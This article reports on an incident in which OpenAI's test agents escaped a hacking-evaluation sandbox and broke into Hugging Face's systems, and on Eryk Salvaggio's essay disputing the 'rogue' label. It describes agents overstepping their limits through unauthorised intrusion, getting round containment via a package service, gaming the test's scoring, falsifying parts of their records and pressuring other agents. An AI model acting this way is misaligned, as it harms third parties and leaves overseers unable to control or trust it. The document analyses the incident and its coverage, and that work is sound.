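# "Models Don't Go Rogue": the dispute over how to describe the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face

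## What happened between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises when the agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts openly available AI models and datasets. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face. Much of the press reported that the agents had "gone rogue". Eryk Salvaggio rejected that description in "Models Don't Go Rogue", an essay in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests. The dispute that followed is about how to describe the events and whom to hold responsible for them.

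Most of the public record comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### The test

A model is a trained AI system, here a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. An agent is one run of a model with a task and some tools, such as a command line, that works through many steps. Many agents can be runs of the same model. OpenAI's agents work in sandboxes, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. A sandbox carries out the actions a model chooses, limits the code the model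 can run, and can keep those actions from reaching anything outside. The versions of the models that customers use also have safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI ran its hacking tests without those filters to measure the most its models could do.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data that serves as proof of entry. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that an agent would fail if it used any other route. Some of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't let anyone in. ExploitGym's developers put the share at 30 to 40%. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

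Every account also uses the terms "reward hacking" and "misalignment". Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's summary gives the old example of a program that kept collecting the same targets in a boat-racing game and never finished the course. Misalignment is broader and means that a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. OpenAI applies both terms to the incident.

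### Notes between agents, May to early July

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work in isolation from one another, but they shared an internal service for installing software packages. The trouble began there on 7 May, according to Fortune (2026), which relies on a report of a talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI's technical report starts on 8 May, with a training run in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not open. The agent tried and failed to get around the block, and happened to leave a file in the package service. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as an improvised message board. They did not need to hack the service to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

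By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the same service. Around that time, one team inside OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the board in early July.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and on-call staff traced it to the test and said there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the volume of agent activity knocked the service out. OpenAI took it offline and closed the weakness the agents had used, and the rebuild incidentally cleared the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, believing it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

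### The intrusion

On 8 July, agents found a new way to reach the internet and a new way to leave each other notes. Wijk and colleagues count more than 50 agents and over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first post on what became the main board. The agents that looked for a way to cheat, and so found the others, usually had impossible tasks.

Agents on the board had worked out within hours how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, so by then they had little need to attack Hugging Face. But the published paper on ExploitGym describes a second check, on how the agent obtained its flag. The agents believed this check was in force and put great effort into fooling it, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. They attacked Hugging Face hoping that records of other ExploitGym runs there would reveal how the scoring worked.

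OpenAI (2026) first said, in its statement of 21 July, that the models broke in to obtain the test solutions. In the METR report, Wijk and colleagues conclude from the messages and the agents' written working that clues about the scorer mattered more than answers. OpenAI's August summary is somewhat closer to their view. It still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. These attacks did not improve the agents' scores.

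On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents began extracting internal data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on the servers. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one server program to administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of linked machines. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the server programs that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for systems that included Hugging Face's internal messaging. Around the start of 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, including every central coordinator that the METR investigators had identified. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July.

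Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). The newspaper attributed them to "two autonomous OpenAI agents", but two was the number of models, and there were about 700 agents.

### Scale

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched on ExploitGym, however, never used the board.

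Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were runs of an unreleased model that OpenAI's technical report describes as internal-only. The METR report calls it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model", while OpenAI's summary and Salvaggio call it IM1. It is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Only a small number of staff used it. The other 5% or so were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, though with the filters on. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had dealt with the board, 122 (about 10%) came from Sol, somewhat more than its share of the attack.

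### Disclosure

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to Willison, a software developer who wrote up OpenAI's later talk, the company said that autonomous AI agents were behind it but did not yet know whose they were. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets its users download.

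OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, its agents had turned back to OpenAI's research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster there. An alert that day led OpenAI staff to investigate. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in its own clean-up. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July.

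OpenAI's first statement gave little detail and was partly misleading. It referred to a "pre-release model", which suggested a product on its way to customers, but a week later OpenAI added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. By 24 July other AI executives were demanding a fuller account, and Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson promising a technical report. On 5 August two OpenAI employees, safety researcher Eric Wallace and security engineer Michael Dalton, told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that the breach had its origins in May. The technical report followed three weeks later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), its main takeaway was that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signals.

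### Who wrote the two reports, and on what terms

OpenAI investigated itself, though the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings and work by METR and Redwood informed its analysis. OpenAI has reason to present its conduct well, so the unfavorable details in its account, such as the 27 June decision to let the test continue, deserve more trust than its reassurances.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote the other report with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they did. The agreement left out the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's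 own systems, the quality of the safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth in the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed at most thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

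They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Still, the two accounts are only partly independent, because OpenAI supplied the evidence for both.

The evidence consisted of the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, the text a model writes as working before it acts or answers. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that these agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified small parts of the record, though every instance that the investigators found was an obvious test. The headline numbers are more secure than claims about what a given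 agent was doing and why, because the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

### Discoveries in September

Outsiders soon reported other incidents. On 4 September the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. It describes about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and says these were probably a different set of agents from those that attacked Hugging Face. On 12 September *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a repository of software packages, in May.

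On 16 September, Reuters reported evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the company's servers as early as 13 May. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, found the evidence, and two outside experts agreed that the activity matched that of OpenAI's agents. Nobody found evidence that the probing had succeeded or that it formed part of the July attack. Claims Journal ran the story on 17 September as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

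OpenAI replied that its technical report had already disclosed the event of 13 May. The researchers disagreed, and the report's account of that day supports them. It describes an agent using an exposed credential to look for the missing protein file, but does not mention any probing of Hugging Face's servers. Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught this behaviour in May. The company had already conceded in August that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that, in the RubyGems case, OpenAI's employees learned that their own AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective had found it.

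## What does the essay "Models Don't Go Rogue" argue?

Eryk Salvaggio is an artist and researcher who writes about how people design and talk about AI. Tech Policy Press' *Eryk Salvaggio* lists him as a Gates Scholar at the University of Cambridge, affiliated with the Max Planck Institute in Rome. He has master's degrees in media and communications and in applied cybernetics, according to metaLAB's *Eryk Salvaggio*, an older profile. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, he argues that OpenAI's own decisions led to the attack on Hugging Face, and that talk of "rogue" models hides the people who made those decisions.

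Salvaggio drafted the essay from an interview on The Data Fix, a podcast by Mél Hogan, a media studies scholar based in Canada. The hour-long interview is episode 89, "Rogue, with Eryk Salvaggio", recorded on 27 August and released on 31 August (Hogan, 2026, *The Data Fix with Dr. Mél Hogan*). In her summary, Hogan asks when AI is going rogue and when companies' oversight is merely sloppy. She adds that people can disbelieve the industry's "doom-hype" and still worry about where the technology is heading.

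The essay appeared in the last days of August 2026, though people often place it in September. Salvaggio describes the reports of 26 August as having come out "this week", and a stored copy dates from 31 August. That is also the most likely publication date, because the essay includes the podcast episode. He therefore wrote before outsiders reported the German wiki, the attack on RubyGems and the probing of Hugging Face in May.

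He was writing against "breathless headlines" and against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had spoken of "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport quoted Patel's line as typical of the online reaction.

### The argument in five steps

Salvaggio doesn't number his points, but they can be put in this order:

1. OpenAI switched off the safeguards, set impossible tasks and left the agents a route to the internet. (A factual premise.)
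2. The 1,200 agents were one model run 1,200 times, not a society of separate minds. (A factual premise about the number of models, with an interpretation attached.)
3. The agents' "reasoning" is text that training has shaped to reach checkable answers. (A factual premise about training, with an interpretation of what reasoning is.)
4. OpenAI should therefore have expected behaviour of this kind. (An inference, and a judgement about what competent developers ought to foresee.)
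5. To say that the models "went rogue" is to hide the people whose decisions led to the attack. (The conclusion, which is partly moral.)

### Safeguards, tasks and the way out

Salvaggio begins by noting that OpenAI had removed the safeguards so that the models would not hold back. He calls the result "Less 'rogue,' more 'off leash.'" He also says OpenAI turned off "all of the model's safety mechanisms", a stronger claim than OpenAI's own account, which says it removed the filters.

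Salvaggio then notes that the agents' discussions were dominated by tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents had, he writes, "a task with no answer, and no way to quit". He illustrates this with a line from one agent, published by METR. The agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, but also that the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway, and it concluded that it should continue. For Salvaggio, the line shows how an impossible task led agents towards the attack. Someone who thinks "rogue" is the right word could also cite it, because the agent had identified the limit before crossing it.

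The agents got out through the package service, a JFrog product called Artifactory. Salvaggio compares it to a prison store, because the agents could not go online themselves but could ask the service to fetch software for them. He says that OpenAI "left a door open", but he also says that the model found an exploit in the service, so by his own account the agents had to break the service's security to get out.

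OpenAI's report largely bears out these three facts, though how far they caused the incident is a separate question.

### One model and the "stochastic flock"

Salvaggio thinks much of the alarm comes from the phrase "1,200 agents", which suggests 1,200 independent systems. All runs of a model share the same training, so their outputs vary only within a certain range. He writes that running 1,000 agents gives 1,000 chances to catch a mistake, "or a chance to make one mistake ...".

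As evidence of this sameness, he cites the short stories that language models write, which often feature a man named Elias in a lighthouse. He also mocks a diagram of a system of agents from Anthropic, another AI developer, in which arrows connect boxes that are all labeled with the name of its model, Claude. He infers that nobody should be surprised if the agents kept arriving at similar approaches to problems with no correct answer. He is also not surprised that they passed notes, since OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate. However, "one model" is a simplification, because Salvaggio himself reports that a small share of the agents were runs of a second model.

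He calls such a collection of runs a "stochastic flock". "Stochastic" means based on probability. The phrase builds on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, which described language models as "stochastic parrots" that reproduce likely patterns from their training data without understanding them. In February 2026, five months before the attack, *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) extended the image to agents, whose outputs feed into one another.

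Salvaggio coined the term in a reply to commentators who said the success of AI agents had proved the technology's critics wrong. He argued that the critics' main objections, such as those about bias, labour and environmental harm, had never depended on AI being useless. He thought agents made several of these problems worse and added new ones. Errors in a chain of agents pile up unseen until something breaks, and the code is harder to audit than a single chatbot answer. He also noted that a flock of parrots is called a pandemonium, a pun he reused in the subtitle of the August essay.

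Salvaggio developed the idea on 20 March in *Toward a Critical Agentic Systems Design Practice*, a talk at the University of California, Berkeley. He said the outputs of these systems can have meaning for people, but "there is nobody there to mean it". He also described the flock as "unmanaged, independently motivated systems" that compete with or depend on one another. That fits poorly with his later use of the term. By August he was using "flock" to mean many runs of a single mechanism, and to stop readers from imagining the shared mind that "swarm" and "hivemind" suggest.

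Salvaggio had doubts about the metaphor himself. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, which he wrote after the Berkeley talk, he said that people often stop listening when they hear "stochastic parrots". He was considering no longer using the parrot image to describe agents, though he did not disagree with the 2021 paper. Downes (2026), a Canadian commentator on education and technology, thought the flock was "a good image, but that's about it".

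In June, Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock* (2026) quoted a more serious objection from a user of the social network Bluesky, who compared the agents to a flock. A flock does things that no single bird intends, so the comparison puts collective behaviour back into the description. This is a good reply to anyone who denies that the agents could do together what one could not do alone. It is a weaker objection to Salvaggio's narrower claim that the agents had no shared mind, because starlings also turn together without one.

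### Reasoning as text

Salvaggio attributes the agents' writing to how developers now train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), engineers give a model questions whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. They reward the text that leads to correct answers, and over many rounds the model becomes more likely to produce such text. Salvaggio compares this to a game of capture-the-flag in which the flag is the answer. He argues that a model trained this way keeps writing as if there were a flag to find even when there isn't one, whether the prompt is a hacking task or a question about which day to visit the barber.

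Salvaggio emphasizes "high-entropy tokens" such as "perhaps" and "maybe". Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits, which is zero when one token is certain and three when eight tokens are equally likely. Strictly, entropy describes these probabilities, not the token the model then picks. Salvaggio uses the term more loosely, for words that leave many continuations open, unlike "nope" or "goodbye". He says the model is more likely to reach the reward the longer it writes.

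He finds one of these words in the note "perhaps answer online?", which he says set off the whole chain of events. OpenAI's technical report instead traces the note-passing to the request for a missing protein file.

From all this he concludes that the language "does not emerge from that reasoning, it is the reasoning". If he means that the text is only a product of training, readers should be slow to find plans or motives in it. But if the text really is the reasoning, reading it is a good way to learn why an agent did what it did, which is how the METR investigators used it.

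### What OpenAI should have expected

Salvaggio accepts that nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. He compares a language model to a pinball machine for words, whose designers have to know how the levers affect one another. OpenAI had trained a model to find weaknesses in software, so he argues it should have expected the model to find them and prepared for that.

This is convincing as a claim about the general danger. In his Berkeley talk, Salvaggio had warned designers not to "expect agents to behave" and had called for something like air traffic control over them. It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen agents attacking another company in the hope of learning how a test was scored, though a developer can know that a hacking test needs strong containment without predicting the victim.

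One of his supporting claims, that OpenAI "didn't even monitor" the model, is wrong. Staff looked into the monitoring alert of 27 June before letting the run continue. The correction helps his case, because the alert gave staff more reason to expect trouble.

### The "system from nowhere"

Salvaggio uses "system from nowhere" for accounts of AI that leave out the people who designed and deployed it. He set out the idea in *The System From Nowhere*, a Cybernetic Forests essay he adapted from a conversation with Zena Assaad on her podcast Responsible Bytes. The essay dates from the first half of August, after OpenAI admitted its part but before the two long reports came out.

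The phrase is a twist on the title of Thomas Nagel's 1986 book *The View From Nowhere*, about the ideal of a detached, objective standpoint. The press critic Jay Rosen had already used Nagel's phrase to criticize journalists who imagine themselves outside the stories they cover. Salvaggio also draws on Donna Haraway, who called the power to see without being seen the "God-trick".

Salvaggio's own point is about where an observer draws the boundary of a system. Someone who draws it around the model sees software that "acts" and "decides", while someone who includes the company sees, in the same events, developers who optimised a model for hacking, removed its blocks and tested it on a machine with a live network connection. Salvaggio coined the term to get journalists and policymakers to draw the wider boundary. He wants them to ask "what human decisions optimized the model to do that?" before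 they ask why the model did something.

He argues that the fault lies with an industry that prizes "research velocity" and keeps raising the stakes, rather than with a single careless engineer. The narrow boundary also hides people with less power, such as those who clean the training data or live near data centres.

Salvaggio held this view before the attack was public knowledge. His *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) made a similar complaint on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The one line he found sensible in the panel's report called design and deployment decisions the "primary drivers of harm". So the August reports gave him new evidence, mainly about the impossible tasks, for a conclusion he had already reached. The conclusion may still be right, but having reached it early may explain why he passes quickly over details that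 fit it badly, such as the lock on the door.

*Models Don't Go Rogue* concludes with a moral charge against people who build and deploy these systems, then hide behind the results and blame the machine. Salvaggio worries that human intelligence is "retreating" in this way.

### Which steps the conclusion needs

"Models Don't Go Rogue" makes two arguments. The first is that if the agents were copies of a single text predictor, there was nobody there to rebel. The second is that OpenAI took risks it should have understood, so an honest description of the attack has to include OpenAI's responsibility.

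The essay's argument about responsibility doesn't depend on its argument about minds. Even if the agents did form a group and have intentions, OpenAI would still have trained them, given them the tasks and failed to contain them. Salvaggio's phrase "off leash" illustrates this, since an owner is responsible for a dog's bite even though the dog has wants of its own.

The argument about responsibility depends much more on whether the attack was foreseeable than on having all three of the opening facts. If no careful developer could have expected the attack, OpenAI would still have caused it, but the charge of incompetence would be much weaker. If some safeguards had stayed on, the argument could still rely on the impossible tasks and the weak barrier.

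Salvaggio's final step is to argue from OpenAI's responsibility that the word "rogue" does harm, but he does not give the support this step needs. The word obscures OpenAI's role only if readers take it as an excuse, and he quotes headlines without showing how readers understood them. A person can consistently say that the models broke the rules and that OpenAI let them. The title makes the stronger claim that no model goes rogue. To defend that claim, Salvaggio needs either the argument about minds or a definition of "rogue" that no model could meet.

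### What Salvaggio concedes

Salvaggio does not say that the attack was fake or that the models are weak. "Agents do succeed at tasks – that's the point," he writes, and he calls what they do "still worth worrying about". He also accepts that newer models do more than repeat patterns from their original training data, because developers now change what the models reproduce and reward some kinds of output over others. In *The System From Nowhere*, he had already said that he did not think such incidents were publicity stunts, though he thought companies used the "rogue" story to cover up poor security.

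These concessions follow from his argument in February that systems that don't work would pose no threat to anyone's job. They also lost him some support among critics of AI. Bender, first author on the "parrots" paper, wrote that she had at first stopped reading his February article at its opening sentence, "AI technology is advancing." She later asked him how he was measuring the advance and who he was arguing with. Salvaggio answered that he had meant the experience of using the products, and that he was arguing with people who thought this progress had refuted work like hers.

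He still objects to the word "rogue". The subtitle of Cybernetic Forests' *Things I Read About AI in 2026* (2026) calls 2026 "the year of rogue AI that wasn't".

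## How did the press, OpenAI and investigators describe the incident?

Press coverage of the attack was more mixed than Salvaggio's criticism of "breathless headlines" suggests. Several large outlets reported that OpenAI's agents "went rogue", and some attributed the phrase to OpenAI, which had not written it. Others described a breach by OpenAI's models after the company had turned off safeguards. The most dramatic language came at the end of August, from a podcaster who drew on the agents' own messages.

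### "Rogue" in the headlines

OpenAI admitted its part in the hack on 21 July. The next day, Deutsche Welle's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue and hacked into Hugging Face". Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* attributed almost the same words to OpenAI's blog post and added that the agent "ran amok during a security test".

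The computer scientist Cal Newport collected more examples in late July. The Hill, a Washington newspaper, wrote that OpenAI "revealed that some of its AI agents went rogue". The Wall Street Journal called the breach "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares". The Associated Press (AP) joked that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, "did warn us".

The word "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's blog post of 21 July, the updates of 28 and 29 July, or the technical report and the summary of 26 August. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." Reporters supplied the word when they paraphrased OpenAI. An employee may have used it in conversation, but Scientific American named the blog post as its source.

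Reporters had some basis for writing that the models "went rogue". In its July statement, OpenAI called the models "hyperfocused" and said they were "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". But OpenAI also wrote that the models ran "with reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely to turn down hacking requests, and headlines with "rogue" in them leave this out.

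Similar headlines are also weaker evidence of a consensus than they seem, because many outlets reuse news agency copy, so one writer's wording can appear in many places. Fatimah's article, for example, credits three agencies: AP, AFP and Reuters.

Other journalists did not use the word "rogue", even on the first day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that models were getting better at complex hacking, "particularly when the safeguards designed to restrict that activity are removed". The trade publication PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Willison wrote that OpenAI had confessed that "it was their agent harness that did this". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps prompting it, so Willison was blaming software that belonged to OpenAI.

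Experts objected to "rogue" early on, some in the same magazine that had used it. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* warned that the word suggests rebellion or malice. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told the magazine, "It's not gone rogue." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word, but only for behaviour far outside what OpenAI had intended. The article with "went rogue" in its headline also quoted Philip Torr, an Oxford professor, who said the model "wasn't malicious".

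Newport rejected the word "rogue" about a month before Salvaggio did, on similar grounds. He wrote that there was no "rogue" agent and that the real issue was OpenAI's "sloppiness". Although he set out to remove human qualities from the story, he also wrote that the harness "dutifully attempted" to carry out the model's plan, which implies that it had a sense of duty.

Some articles used dramatic language while putting pressure on OpenAI. On 24 July, Fortune covered AI executives' demands for a fuller account from the company, and one of the questions it printed was "How did it rationalize its behavior?" Five days later, a Fortune (2026) reporter compared Hugging Face's 23-page account of the attack to a "sci-fi novel" and noted the pressure on OpenAI to publish its own. In September, Claims Journal put "OpenAI's Rogue Agents" in the headline of a Reuters story about warning signs the company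 had missed in May.

These few examples show that the word "rogue" was prominent in the coverage for at least two months, but not how often the press used it. Readers could also find the opposing view, including Salvaggio's main point about human carelessness, well before he published it. His premise holds for a set of conspicuous headlines, but only a proper count could show whether it holds for the coverage as a whole.

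### From one agent to a swarm

Early headlines described a single agent or model, as the companies themselves had done. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it blamed "an autonomous agent framework" that worked through "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", according to Scientific American. The "swarm" refers to virtual computers. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model was behind the attack, so it could hardly have named a responsible company.

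OpenAI's July statement also refers to "an AI agent", though it mentions two models. The July headlines described one escaped machine. After the August reports put the number of agents at about 700, commentators began to describe a secret society of machines. Salvaggio objected to both descriptions.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation and said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", Axios reported. Hugging Face hosts open models, so this view also suited its business.

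### Who does what in OpenAI's sentences

OpenAI titled its July statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title names no perpetrator and presents OpenAI as one of the two companies dealing with the incident. The statement's text describes the models as finding weaknesses, exploiting them and searching for secret information. It mentions a human team when it describes the discovery: "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally."

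The headings of OpenAI's August technical report follow a similar pattern. Agents are the grammatical subject of four of the 20 lettered headings, and all four are about the attack or misuse of the package service, for example "Agents compromised Artifactory, leading to an outage in early July".

OpenAI is the subject of seven headings, and in each it does something useful. It tests its models to make them safer, detects the agents' behaviour, and identifies third parties whose exposed credentials the agents had used. In the other four it improves its security, oversight, training and incident response. The remaining nine headings have subjects such as "security controls" or "persistence". None of the 20 describes a mistake by OpenAI. One reads "Cybersecurity evaluations like ExploitGym were conducted in a secure environment", even though the agents had escaped from that environment.

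In the body of the report, several human failures also lack a human subject:

- "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7." Nobody in this sentence decides to resume them.
- The message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". A reader can't tell whether the leaders asked about it, or whether the team that had noticed it in May tried to tell them.
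- Some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Here the signals are the subject, and the people who received them are missing.
- In one training task, an agent copied a hidden program that it was supposed to recreate, which "led to positive RL reward". RL is reinforcement learning. OpenAI had designed the reward, but the sentence doesn't mention the company.

Writers have good reasons to make agents the subject of much of the story. The agents sent the commands, and no person was directing them. Someone reconstructing a break-in from computer logs has to write that an agent found a credential or copied a file, because that is what happened. Companies also often leave individual employees out of incident reports so that staff will admit mistakes without fear of punishment. That explains why no engineer is named, but not why some of the sentences about the company's decisions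 leave out the company itself.

OpenAI did name its failings in its technical report. It wrote that "OpenAI had provided the agents with shared Artifactory credentials" and that it had given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its public products allow. The report also includes the on-call staff's advice on 27 June that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI was franker still in its summary for general readers. It wrote that it "did not extend" the safeguards on its public products to all internal tests, and admitted that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the tests involved. It estimated that the system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also admitted fault by writing that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, where the technical report had said "could have".

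OpenAI therefore disclosed a good deal that was unfavourable to it. Anyone who read only the headings would miss nearly all of it.

The summary is also the more dramatic of the two documents. In it, OpenAI described an "ecosystem" of agents and a "swarm". It wrote that agents "set their sights on" OpenAI's networks and that one agent "forgot its initial qualms". It added that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence" and gave examples of agents getting in each other's way. Critics later accused a podcaster of turning the incident into a drama, but some of the drama was in OpenAI's own account.

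In the technical report's security lessons for other organisations, OpenAI called the attack "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". It advised companies to upgrade their defences and use AI more for protection. OpenAI sells AI that can do this work, and in July it had invited security teams to apply for access to its models. So it had a commercial reason to describe the agents as formidable, although the scale of the break-in supports the description.

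### Named agents in the METR report

Agents are the grammatical subject even more often in the METR report, partly because of what OpenAI and the investigators agreed to examine. OpenAI requested one of the seven questions, on whether ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour. None of the seven covers what OpenAI's staff knew about the message board or why they let the tests continue, so a report that answers them will naturally describe mostly what the agents did.

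Wijk and colleagues also refer to agents by their handles on the board. PHASEONE10841, which named itself after its ExploitGym task, started the main board. JAN183411 was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and became a coordinator of the attack. The handles let a reader follow one agent through several days of events, and they also make it easy to think of the agents as characters.

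The investigators were at first unsure whether each handle belonged to one agent. They mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. By then they had a much fuller set of transcripts and could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. This made them more confident that a handle usually stood for the same agent throughout, though they found some cases of mistaken identity.

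The agents' own records include one such case, in which an agent announced on 13 July that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, which lets readers check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day, less than 1% of the more than 63,000 messages on the board that were not files. For nearly all the others, the match between handle and agent depends on the investigators' tracing. A consistent handle shows only that one run of a model kept using one name, not whether that run had a personality.

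Wijk and colleagues wrote that agents that found the board "often expressed great excitement", and quoted lines such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". "Expressed" is a careful verb because it describes the text and leaves open whether an agent felt anything. But OpenAI limited word-for-word extracts, so the investigators paraphrased many passages and inserted the label "Excitement" in several of them. Readers can't see the original words in those passages.

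The theme of altruism comes partly from the agents themselves. Some set up scripts to send the others information about the scorer after their own tasks had ended, when they could no longer benefit. One agent reasoned that this "would be altruistic", according to the investigators' paraphrase. But the agent that had proposed the idea deleted its own script near the end of its task because it decided the risk of failing was too high. Quoting only the first agent would therefore overstate the evidence of selflessness.

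The investigators also describe "recruiters", long-running agents that a coordinating agent assigned to find others with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues write that the recruiters "would sometimes apply significant pressure", and they call the experiments "self-risking".

They also warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of their reading, might "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". This caveat matters most for the colourful episodes, which are the ones commentators repeated.

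### "Civilizations"

Patel published *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* on the last weekend of August, a few days after the two reports. He meant it as an account "in plain English". Olson (2026) listed some of its imagery in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, a Bloomberg Opinion column. Patel speculated about the frustration agents "felt", called the end of an agent's run a "death", and wrote of a "conspiracy" and "brave comrades" who "sacrificed" themselves. He compared one coordinating agent to Philip II of Macedon and another to Alexander the Great. Olson pointed out that neither report mentions civilizations.

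Some of this imagery is based on events that readers can check in the record. One agent ran an experiment that was likely to make it fail its own task so that others could learn from the result, though "sacrificed" is a strong word for that. "Civilization" also has some basis, since the agents developed conventions for sharing files, claiming jobs and vetoing each other's plans, and newcomers adopted them. But the word suggests far more than four or five days of messages about how to cheat on a test. Neither report could support what Patel wrote about the agents' feelings.

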